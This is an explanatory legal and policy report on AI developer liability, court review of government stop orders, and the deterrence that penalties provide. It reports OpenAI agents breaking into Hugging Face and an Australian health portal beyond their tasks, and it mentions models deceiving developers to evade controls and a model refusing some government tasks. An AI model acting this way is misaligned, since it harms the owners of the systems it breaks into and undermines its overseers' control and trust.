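A claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than the law requires or than people are entitled to expect, and a court can take into account the product's ability to keep learning after its release.

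An ordinary user could rarely prove a defect inside a language model, so the directive makes claims easier to prove. Once the claimant has presented a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the company can try to rebut this. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

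Under these rules, someone injured after following a chatbot's medical advice could produce the chat and their medical records, then ask for the company's safety tests. The company could reasonably reply that the directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. It could also cite a 2021 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that printing harmful health advice about horseradish did not make a newspaper a defective product. Unlike a newspaper, a chatbot composes its advice for one user and can ask about their illness, which weakens the comparison, but no court has yet applied the directive to a chatbot.

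The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Only individuals can claim, so a company like Hugging Face could not use it to recover its losses after a break-in.

### When the harm is larger than the company

The prospect of paying damages should make a company more careful, but only up to the amount it can pay. Damages beyond that amount would bankrupt the company without increasing its loss.

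Suppose a developer with assets of $10 billion could take a precaution that reduces the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 2% to 1%. The expected benefit to everyone is

1% × $100 billion = $1 billion.

The developer can lose at most $10 billion, so its own expected benefit is

1% × $10 billion = $100 million.

If the precaution costs $300 million, it is worth more than three times that to society, but a developer that considers only its liability will not pay for it. The largest AI companies could pay far more than $10 billion, so only an enormous disaster would cause more harm than they could pay for. A much smaller disaster would exceed what a small company with a capable model could pay.

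Nuclear power had this problem from the start. In 1957 private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor, far less than a serious accident might cost. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which has since developed into a system with two layers. The operator of each large plant must buy $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of every reactor in the country contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, whether or not they did anything wrong. With 95 reactors in the pool, the second layer comes to

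95 × $158 million ≈ $15 billion,

which makes about $15.5 billion in total. Above that, the operators' liability ends, and Congress decides whether to provide more.

Under this system, victims can still be paid if one operator goes bankrupt, and they don't have to prove negligence after an accident that the NRC officially classes as extraordinary. But $15.5 billion would cover less than a sixth of a $100 billion accident. The owners also pay at most about $25 million per reactor a year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. No accident has required the full amount. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

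The pool is better at compensating victims than at deterring carelessness, because careless and careful operators owe the same $158 million per reactor. Operators have two other reasons to be careful. They all pay for each other's accidents, which gives them reason to watch each other, and after Three Mile Island they set up an institute that inspects and rates every plant. An operator can also lose the reactor, which may be worth billions. An AI developer would still have its model after a disaster and could keep selling it unless somebody stopped it.

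An AI pool would also have far fewer members. If it consisted of the six companies that signed the White House pledge in September, each would have to be liable for $2.5 billion to match the nuclear industry's second layer. Insurers would have almost no accident record on which to base a premium for the first layer.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed another solution in 2024. When a developer causes a small accident that could have been a disaster, courts would add punitive damages for the risk it took. In the example above, the developer can't pay for $90 billion of the harm. If there were 20 near misses for every disaster, each would have to cost the developer an extra $4.5 billion. The developer would then pay for the whole risk while it still had the money. But nobody knows how many near misses there are per disaster, and the Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should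 rarely reach ten times the actual compensation. For a break-in that cost its victim $5 million to clean up, punitive damages would usually have to be less than $50 million.

### What followed the break-ins of 2026

Hugging Face probably had the best claim. California's computer crime law lets the owner of a hacked system sue for its losses, and since January 2026 state law has barred developers from using an AI's autonomy as a defence. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, chose not to sue. He asked OpenAI to publish complete records of what the agents did and to give researchers $100 million of computing power to work on defences. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either, according to Jacobs in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*.

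On 29 September a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, sued in a California court, arguing that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control (Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). The suit relies on the computer crime law and the state's Unfair Competition Law. The nonprofit may have trouble suing under either, because the first gives a claim to the computer's owner and the second requires a private claimant to have lost money or property itself.

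California Attorney General Rob Bonta's lawsuit of 16 November alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with rights that everyone shares. US courts disagree about how broadly nuisance law applies. California used it to make paint companies pay for removing lead from homes, but Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to apply it to the marketing of opioids. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI developer has found, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published independent reports, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

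The FTC is investigating Anthropic as well as OpenAI. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on 15 October that the agency had demanded documents about safety incidents from both companies. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*, each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers safeguards, marketing and privacy, and the agency also intends to question senior executives under oath. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson suggested in September that developers should be liable for harm when the agents in their hacking tests break into real systems.

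To win in court, the FTC would have to connect the break-ins to consumers. It could argue that the companies deceived customers about safety, or that poor security caused people substantial injury they could not reasonably avoid. The deception claim looks easier, since it depends on what the companies promised, not on how much damage the agents did.

In June, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got into private files on a Medicare statistics portal in Australia. OpenAI notified the government on 10 September and says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). In October, Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologised to members of parliament and described new internal controls (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal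 breach*).

Australia may get no redress beyond the apology. The federal police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that OpenAI is not expected to face consequences. Hacking offences generally require intent, which is hard to prove against a company whose agent did something nobody had asked for. A government review has therefore suggested a new offence of "failure to prevent". Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that a developer would commit this offence if its model caused harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Prosecutors would then have to prove that the company's precautions were inadequate, and its own test records might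 be enough to do so.

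## Court review of stop orders

No US court has yet ruled on an order that took an AI model off the market. The Commerce Department lifted its June controls on Fable and Mythos before a judge considered them. Two courts have issued conflicting rulings on the Defense Department's decision to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", but that label restricts only government work. Lawyers assessing other stop orders have to reason from cases about encryption, wind farms and building land.

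### Whether Congress gave officials the power

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute allows. Judges had previously accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance must also show that Congress clearly granted it.

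An order that switches off a product for hundreds of millions of people seems to fall under the major questions doctrine. The government could reply that the doctrine does not cover national security, as Justice Kavanaugh has argued. In the 2026 case that struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs, three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine and the other three relied on ordinary statutory interpretation. A developer could also rely on ordinary interpretation and argue that hosted access is not an export. Harvard Law Review called the legal backing for the June order "novel and uncertain".

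A court might never reach these arguments. People who sue a federal agency usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge set aside a decision that exceeds the agency's authority, skips a required procedure or has no sensible explanation. The Export Control Reform Act exempts export-control decisions from this review. *Loper Bright* also rests on the Administrative Procedure Act, so the exemption may reduce its weight in export-control cases too.

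A developer could still claim that the agency acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its powers, but it would have to show an obvious violation of the statute. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared such claims to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate last throw in American football. The Chinese textile company Changji Esquel made an ultra vires claim after Commerce restricted exports to it over alleged forced labour, but in 2022 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to block the restriction. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin also rejected an ultra vires claim by Anthropic, although she ruled for the company on nearly everything else.

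The June order might have been more vulnerable to a court challenge than most, because skipping the public comment period would have violated a specific command from Congress. But a challenger would also have had to defeat Lutnick's other legal ground, the rule on military-intelligence users.

Even when a statute limits court review, judges assume that Congress did not mean to exclude constitutional claims unless it says so very clearly. A developer's arguments about speech and fair procedure may therefore matter more against an export-control order than its arguments about the statute.

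### Whether stopping a model restricts speech

In the 1990s, Americans needed an export licence to publish strong encryption software online. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued so that he could publish a program he had written. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, agreed that source code is speech, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The panel held that the licence was a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking.

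*Would It Even Be Constitutional to Pause AI?* (Rinehart, 2024) treats *Bernstein* as the benchmark, but *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) points out that it is not binding. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before they did. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code. That ruling still stands, though the court sent the case back to a lower court without deciding whether the licensing rule was lawful.

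These cases give less support for treating model weights as speech, because programmers can learn from reading source code but people learn little from reading billions of numbers. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They also think it protects text that people use a model to create, so an order against a hosted model could restrict its users' speech even if the developer has no claim of its own.

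The government can sometimes justify such a restriction. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that banned the video app in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the law burdened speech. It asked whether the law served an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and whether it burdened much more speech than necessary. The Court held that preventing China from collecting data on 170 million American users was a sufficient reason, and it largely accepted the government's predictions about what China might do.

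An order based on a model's hacking skills would probably face the same test as the TikTok law, because officials would be objecting to what the model can do, not to opinions in its answers. But Congress itself passed the TikTok law, and the government defended it with a substantial record. Judges have less reason to accept predictions in a letter that gives no evidence.

Mark and Scher expect courts to treat a licence to release a model as an administrative prior restraint, which the government may impose if it follows certain procedures. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide within a short, fixed time, go to court promptly if it wanted to block a film, and prove there that the Constitution did not protect the film. A ban on publishing AI research would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show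 that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

The request that delayed GPT-5.6 had no deadline and no court approval. To challenge it in court, OpenAI would first have had to prove that the supposedly voluntary request was an order. Anthropic's draft bill comes closer to what *Freedman* requires, because a judge would have to agree before a stop order took effect. A licence that depended on the political content of a model's answers, as in China, would almost certainly be unconstitutional in the United States.

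### Notice, evidence and urgency

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take away liberty or property without due process of law. How much process is due depends on a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits. Judges weigh three things:

- how much the person or company stands to lose;
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how far a better one would help;
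- what the better procedure would cost the government, including the harm from delay.

Speed matters most when a dangerous model is in public use, so this balance could allow officials to stop the model first and hear the developer afterwards. Once the model is off, a prompt hearing is a small burden for the government, while each extra day of waiting is a heavy one for the developer and its customers.

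The D.C. Circuit dealt with secret evidence in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, had bought four wind farm projects in Oregon near airspace used by the US Navy. CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, objected, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell. Although the law barred courts from reviewing the President's decision, the court held that Ralls could challenge the procedure and was entitled to notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it. The court did not overturn the order to sell.

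In August 2026 the same court applied similar reasoning to Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Defense Department had listed as a "Chinese military company". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reads that case as normally requiring officials to disclose their unclassified material before they label a company a security risk. They may wait until afterwards only if they show a particular need for urgency.

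Under these cases, Anthropic would have had a good claim to see the unclassified evidence against Fable, at least within days of the shutdown. Its customers would have had a weaker claim, because users of a suspended model are in a similar position to the nursing home residents in *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980). The Supreme Court held that those residents had no right to a hearing before the government withdrew the home's certification, because the decision affected them only indirectly.

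### Whether a pause takes property

The government must pay compensation when it takes private property for public use, and a regulation can count as a taking if it is severe enough. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), landowners near Lake Tahoe could not build for 32 months while officials studied how development was damaging the lake. They argued that the moratorium had taken the entire value of their land for that period, so compensation should be automatic.

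The Supreme Court disagreed, 6–3. It refused to treat 32 months of ownership as a separate piece of property, because the land would recover its value once the ban ended. Judges must instead consider the size of the loss, what the owner could reasonably expect when investing, and the character of the government's action. (German courts gave weight to similar expectations when they made the state compensate nuclear operators.) The Court worried that automatic compensation would lead officials to rush decisions or give up moratoriums. It also thought any moratorium longer than a year might deserve special scepticism.

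A frontier model loses value much faster than land. Suppose it earns nearly all its income in the 12 months before rivals overtake it. An 18-day halt takes up

18 ÷ 365 ≈ 5%

of that time, so a claim for compensation would be weak. A 32-month halt would last more than twice as long as the model's whole commercial life, and the developer would get back a product that hardly anyone wanted. The Court's main reason for refusing automatic compensation at Lake Tahoe, that the value returns, would then not apply.

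But in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) the Court said that owners of goods, unlike owners of land, should expect that new regulation might make their property worthless for sale. After the events of 2026, a developer could not easily claim to be surprised by regulation of a model with strong hacking skills. A developer might therefore be compensated for a long pause, but would be unwise to count on it.

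Customers again have less protection. In 1918 the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output of steel plate, so a buyer named Omnia could not enforce a valuable contract. The Supreme Court ruled in 1923 that the government had frustrated the contract but had not taken it, and owed Omnia nothing.

### The European equivalents

A developer challenging the European Commission could rely on proportionality, a general principle that US law lacks. EU judges ask whether a measure can achieve its aim, whether a milder one would be enough, and whether the burden is excessive. The June order would have been open to challenge under this test. For example, it cut off the UK's AI Security Institute while the institute was testing the models, and a narrower order could have exempted it.

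The court can annul a decision if the Commission wrongly denied the developer its right to be heard and the developer might have defended itself better with a hearing.

A lawsuit does not by itself suspend a stop order. The developer has to ask for interim relief and show that it has an arguable case, that it faces serious and irreparable harm, and that the balance of interests favours it. Lost income rarely counts as irreparable unless it threatens the company's survival. In 1999, Pfizer asked the court to suspend the EU's ban on its antibiotic. The court refused, and gave its final judgment in September 2002. A frontier model kept off the market for three years would be obsolete even if its developer won.

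### How the Legion lawsuit ended without a ruling

Anthropic did not sue over the June order, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Some of its programmers are Canadians working in Canada, and they could not do their jobs once Anthropic's models went offline, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion filed its complaint in a federal court in Washington on 23 June, arguing that it was permanently losing ground to competitors.

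MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable. Legion also alleged that the order exceeded the export-control law, the emergency powers law and the Administrative Procedure Act. According to Harvard Law Review, it argued that Fable and its answers were protected "informational materials". The exemption from ordinary review would have been a serious obstacle to the Administrative Procedure Act claim, and *Omnia* suggests that the contract would not have entitled Legion to compensation.

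Commerce withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case. Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said the case was about whether an agency can cut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (quoted in Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026).

Federal courts decide only live disputes, so a case usually becomes moot when the government withdraws the order. Legion could have tried to continue under either of two exceptions. The first applies if an order is too short for anyone to litigate fully and the same claimant can reasonably expect another. The Supreme Court has treated two years as too short, so an 18-day order would be short enough. The second applies if a defendant stops voluntarily and cannot show that it will not start again. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Court let a man continue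 his lawsuit over the No Fly List although the government had already removed him from it. Legion could have pointed out that Lutnick had expressly reserved the right to bring the controls back.

But Legion had little to gain from litigating over an order that no longer affected it. It already had access to Fable, the Administrative Procedure Act does not provide damages, and Legion would have had to pay its lawyers.

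Even urgent court review can be slow. In Anthropic's other litigation, the D.C. Circuit took 28 days to reject the company's emergency request to suspend the supply-chain designation, and 200 days from the start of the case to rule on the case, according to dates in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The controls on Fable lasted 18 days. An agency that lifts every order within a few weeks may never have to defend one in court, even if it isn't trying to avoid review.

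Courts do review emergency orders that last longer. On 4 December 2026 the D.C. Circuit refused to reconsider its ruling against an Energy Department emergency order to keep a Michigan coal plant open (Goldberg (2026), in *DC Circ. Stands By Wipeout Of Energy Dept. Coal Plant Order*). Congress could make short AI orders reviewable too, by setting a deadline for judges, as it did in aviation, or by letting companies claim compensation for losses from unlawful orders. Courts could still decide a compensation claim after the order ended.

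### Two rulings on Anthropic as a "supply chain risk"

In autumn 2025 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to let it use Claude, the company's family of models, for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide the models without restrictions.

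Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. In early March the Defense Department issued formal designations under two procurement laws. Anthropic challenged one in California and the other in Washington.

| | Federal district court in California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
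|---|---|---|
| What the court reviewed | The President's and Hegseth's broad bans, and a designation under a defence procurement law | A designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Main reason for the government's action | Punishment for public criticism | Refusal of an essential contract term |
| Due process | The department should have given notice and a chance to respond first | Prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision were enough |
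| Result | Permanent injunction for Anthropic | The exclusion from defence work stands |

To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial motive. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without them, not just that it could have. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied partly on officials' words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and a department memo cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

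The government's conduct also contradicted its stated fear that Anthropic would sabotage its software. Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security, and after the designation an official told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The same restrictions had applied for two years, and in that time the department had given Anthropic top secret clearance.

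Judge Lin's findings on procedure show what a hearing can do. The department's four-page memo warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic cannot access or change a model once the department has deployed it, and the department tests each new model before deploying it. Officials could have learned this by asking. The government no longer defended the memo's claim in court.

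The D.C. Circuit nevertheless found "ample support" for the other designation, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that the restrictions Anthropic had trained into Claude had already caused it to refuse some government tasks, so a defence system might "fail to engage" when needed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had later resolved those refusals. The court also rejected Anthropic's argument that the law requires malice.

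Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress wrote the law to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to deal with an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. She warned that contractors would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat.

The rulings conflict less than their results suggest, because the D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower measure. A military buyer can reasonably reject a product that may refuse an order. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, criticises the California decision for giving this concern too little weight. But the concern does not explain why Hegseth barred contractors from dealing with Anthropic on work unrelated to the military. The California ruling is more convincing on motive, since the department could simply have stopped buying Claude. The D.C.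 Circuit's view is easier to accept for the exclusion alone, which follows fairly directly from the refused contract term.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves the Defense Department's exclusion of Anthropic in force. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing the department's demands (Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases. No decision appears to have become public by early December.

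The litigation is only partly encouraging for a developer that suspects a stop order is a pretext. Anthropic won in California largely because officials had announced their motives on social media and in a memo. Lutnick's June letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, so a challenger would have had much less evidence to use. A law that requires written reasons therefore also helps the developer by letting a court compare those reasons with what officials did before and afterwards.

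A company with strong evidence may still not get quick relief. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that in April the D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm but left the designation in place. The court gave more weight to military needs during an active conflict than to one company's financial losses. Commerce would presumably make a similar argument if a court considered suspending an order against a dangerous model.

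### Whether licensing needs a new law

Mark and Scher conclude that a licensing system for AI models would probably be constitutional, but that Congress would have to create it. Scher works at MIRI, which wants a halt to frontier development, so he has some reason to favour the view that licensing is constitutional. Rinehart, writing for the conservative think tank AEI, is more sceptical of a pause but agrees that Congress would have to act. He found no clear power to stop domestic AI work in either the Defense Production Act or the President's emergency powers.

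The constitutional question is less certain. Rinehart cites John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, who thinks there is a good but untested argument that the First Amendment protects the right to train a model on lawfully obtained data. A court that accepted this argument might still allow limits on training, just as the Supreme Court allowed limits on TikTok, but it would demand better evidence and a narrower law. Legislators could reduce the risk of a court striking down the law by limiting it to dangerous capabilities and including the deadlines and court review that *Freedman* requires.

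A general licensing requirement more clearly needs legislation than a single emergency order does. An agency that used an old statute to require approval for every frontier model would be claiming a major new power, and it would probably lose in court. A brief order against one model raises the same legal doubt, but the order may end before anyone can get a ruling, and export-control law limits what a judge can examine.

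Congress could settle the question of authority by statute. Mark and Scher worry that ordinary rule-making is too slow for AI. An agency generally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to them before the rule takes effect, and developers may release several new models in that time. A statute could avoid some of this delay by defining the emergency power itself and letting the agency update technical thresholds through a faster procedure.

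## What makes a developer obey a stop order

Anthropic took two models offline within hours of receiving a letter with a doubtful legal basis. DeepSeek kept its website open to Italians in 2025, although Italy's privacy regulator had ordered it to stop processing their data under a law written for such cases. A developer's obedience clearly depends on more than whether the order would survive in court. For a stop order to work properly, five things have to be true:

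1. Officials know about the system and the danger.
2. The order reaches somebody who controls the system.
3. That person or company can stop what the order covers and leave the rest running.
4. Outsiders can check that it has stopped.
5. Disobeying costs the developer more than it earns.

The third condition can fail even when the developer obeys. In June, Anthropic could comply only by also cutting off Americans, whom the order did not cover.

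### How officials find out

Outsiders use a hosted model every day, so some will notice its faults. Amazon's researchers, for example, found the bypass that led to the June order. When only the developer's staff use a model, officials depend mostly on what the company tells them.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. Illinois has a similar rule, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). A company could train a model, use it heavily and replace it between two summaries.

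Illinois and New York give developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois and California shorten their deadlines to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

But California's definition of a reportable incident is narrow. In most cases somebody must have died or been injured, or a catastrophic risk must have caused harm. The main exception is a model that deceives its own developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. That does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. There is no sign that the Hugging Face break-in injured anyone or came near the law's $1 billion threshold for catastrophic damage, so OpenAI may not have had to report it under SB 53.

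Employees can also report a developer to officials, and Illinois's SB 315 forbids developers to punish covered employees who report a specific and substantial danger. It also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with directors every quarter, except any director whom a report accuses. Wilson Sonsini says covered employees in California can sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees. However, late changes to California's SB 53 removed contractors from whistleblower protection, according to a bill analysis for the state legislature.

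### Reaching the developer and checking the halt

According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the three state laws cover any developer whose models people in those states can use, which includes practically every major developer in the world. But a state could have trouble collecting a penalty from a Chinese company with no American assets.

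Some laws require developers to name someone the regulator can contact. From January 2027, Illinois will require large developers to file a statement giving their addresses, their main owners and three contacts, one of whom must answer the state's questions. A developer that does not file is barred from operating a frontier model in Illinois, but the penalty is only $1,000 a day. The EU AI Act requires most foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, whom the Commission can contact. An order may also have to name the cloud companies that sell access to a developer's model.

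Anyone with an account can send a hosted model a request to check whether it is off. Nobody outside the company can test an internal model this way, and checking that a training run has stopped is harder still. Illinois's yearly audits, once they begin, might find a breach only months after it happened. Even the developer may not be sure whether it has complied, as the flaws in OpenAI's monitoring showed.

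Stopping only some internal use is also hard, because a developer may need the model to repair the fault. During OpenAI's autumn pause, its agents tested the company's defences, and an order to switch everything off would have ended those tests.

### The price of disobedience

Let q be the probability that officials catch and punish the developer, S the size of the sanction, and G what the developer gains by carrying on. The threat of a sanction is enough to deter a developer that cares only about money when

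q × S > G.

For a hosted model, the chance q of being caught and penalized is close to 1 if the developer is within officials' reach, because it cannot hide a public service. But if a company expects to gain $50 million from another month of forbidden internal use and thinks it has a 10% chance of being caught, the sanction would have to exceed $500 million to deter it.

The effect of a fine depends on the size of the developer paying it. The table uses a developer with a run rate of $40 billion a year, or about $110 million a day. A run rate is sales over a recent period, often a month, scaled up to a year. It is not audited revenue, and it overstates the gain from disobeying a stop order because it does not subtract the cost of running the model.

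The figures for general-purpose models come from the European Commission's *Article 101*, and those for banned practices come from Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*. California's ceiling comes from Counsel Stack's *California Statutes*, and New York's comes from AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). The export penalties come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

| Law | Highest penalty | Time to earn it at $110 million a day |
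|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | About 11 days, if turnover was also $40 billion |
| EU AI Act, banned practices | 7% of turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher | About 26 days, on the same assumption |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 13 minutes |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 13 minutes, then 39 |
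| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 13 minutes, then 39 |
| US export controls, civil | $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher, per violation | About 4 minutes at the lower figure |
| US export controls, criminal | $1 million per violation, and up to 20 years in prison for individuals | 13 minutes for the fine |

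The state penalties used to be higher. Earlier versions of SB 53 set a maximum of $10 million, and New York's law went up to $30 million. But this developer earns $10 million in about two hours and $30 million in about six and a half. At $1 million per violation, a court would have to find 110 violations a day to take away a full day's revenue.

None of the three states can yet order a frontier model off the market under these laws, so the penalties mainly affect incident reporting. An 18-day halt would cost this developer nearly $2 billion in revenue. If it thinks an honest incident report has more than about a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing such a halt, staying silent and paying the $1 million penalty would be cheaper, even if officials were certain to find out. A power to stop models can therefore discourage reporting and leave officials less informed, unless concealment is itself a ground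 for suspension, as it was for Cruise's driverless cars.

The EU avoids most of this problem. As ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* shows, the same maximum fine applies whether a provider withholds information from the Commission, refuses it access for an evaluation or ignores its request to withdraw the model.

The 11 days in the table may be too high or too low. The maximum fine depends on the previous year's turnover, so if the company has doubled its sales since then, the maximum is $600 million, or between five and six days' revenue. But a European order would stop only European sales. If those were a fifth of the total, the company would be risking $1.2 billion, or 55 days of European revenue, to protect about $22 million a day.

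That would be a good deterrent if the Commission could impose the fine within two months, but it took about 13 months in its first cases under the Digital Markets Act. In that time the developer would earn more than $8 billion in Europe, about seven times the fine. Article 101 provides for no daily penalty, so once the expected fine has reached the ceiling, another week of disobedience adds nothing to it. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, the Court of Justice has unlimited jurisdiction over these fines, so it can reduce a fine or raise it, though presumably not above the ceiling. A US judge enforcing an injunction can fine a company in contempt for every day it disobeys. If the daily fine is larger than the daily gain, the company does best to stop at once.

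Export-control fines can add up if a court treats each foreign customer as a separate violation. For 1,000 customers, the civil maximum would be at least $300 million, and Fable had far more than 1,000 users. Prison is probably the stronger threat, because a company can pay its executives' fines but they would have to serve any sentence themselves. Criminal liability requires a wilful breach, and an executive who had read Lutnick's letter could hardly claim not to know about the licence requirement. The executive could still argue that hosted access is not an export, but few people would want to risk 20 years in prison on that argument.

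### Pressure outside the law

Governments also buy AI, so a developer that refuses a request may lose the sale. The Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI signed a contract for classified work with the Defense Department the day after the government acted against Anthropic for trying to negotiate its own terms. Developers also depend on a few suppliers of chips and cloud computing. If officials pressured one of these suppliers into cutting off a developer, the developer might have to stop serving customers before any court heard the case.

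A request with no legal force can still affect a company's position in court. If a developer keeps a model running after officials warn it about a fault, anyone injured afterwards can use the warning as evidence that the developer knew of the danger. Business customers may also leave a supplier that ignored such a warning, or one they expect the government to shut down.

OpenAI may have had several reasons for agreeing to delay GPT-5.6, but it had just seen Anthropic resist the government twice, over military use and reportedly over Fable, and suffer for it both times.

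The legal scholar J. Benton Heath writes in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) that the June executive order had already relied on broad discretion and bypassed ordinary rule-making. Informal pressure gives officials even more freedom, because they don't have to publish a reason that anyone could challenge. It works best on companies that want something from the government. A foreign developer that sells nothing to the US government and uses chips it already owns has little reason to comply.

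### How a promise becomes enforceable

Developers make many safety promises that no law requires. Such a promise can become enforceable in four ways.

Consumer protection law forbids deception, so the FTC or a state attorney general can take action against a company that advertises a safeguard it does not use. SB 53 similarly bans false statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

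A company can also make its promises binding by settling with the FTC under a consent order, which sets specific duties and carries civil penalties for each breach. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking a 2012 order on user privacy. That was about 9% of its previous year's revenue, three times the EU's percentage cap on fines for providers of general-purpose models. The European Commission can similarly make a provider's commitments binding under Article 93, and a provider that broke them would probably risk a fine under Article 101.

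Under a fourth, newer route, California and Illinois can penalise a large developer for failing to follow its own published safety framework. California's SB 53 requires the framework to describe the thresholds the company uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the precautions it takes, and how it reviews them when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. If a company writes that it will not release a model above a certain threshold without particular safeguards, releasing it without them breaks state law.

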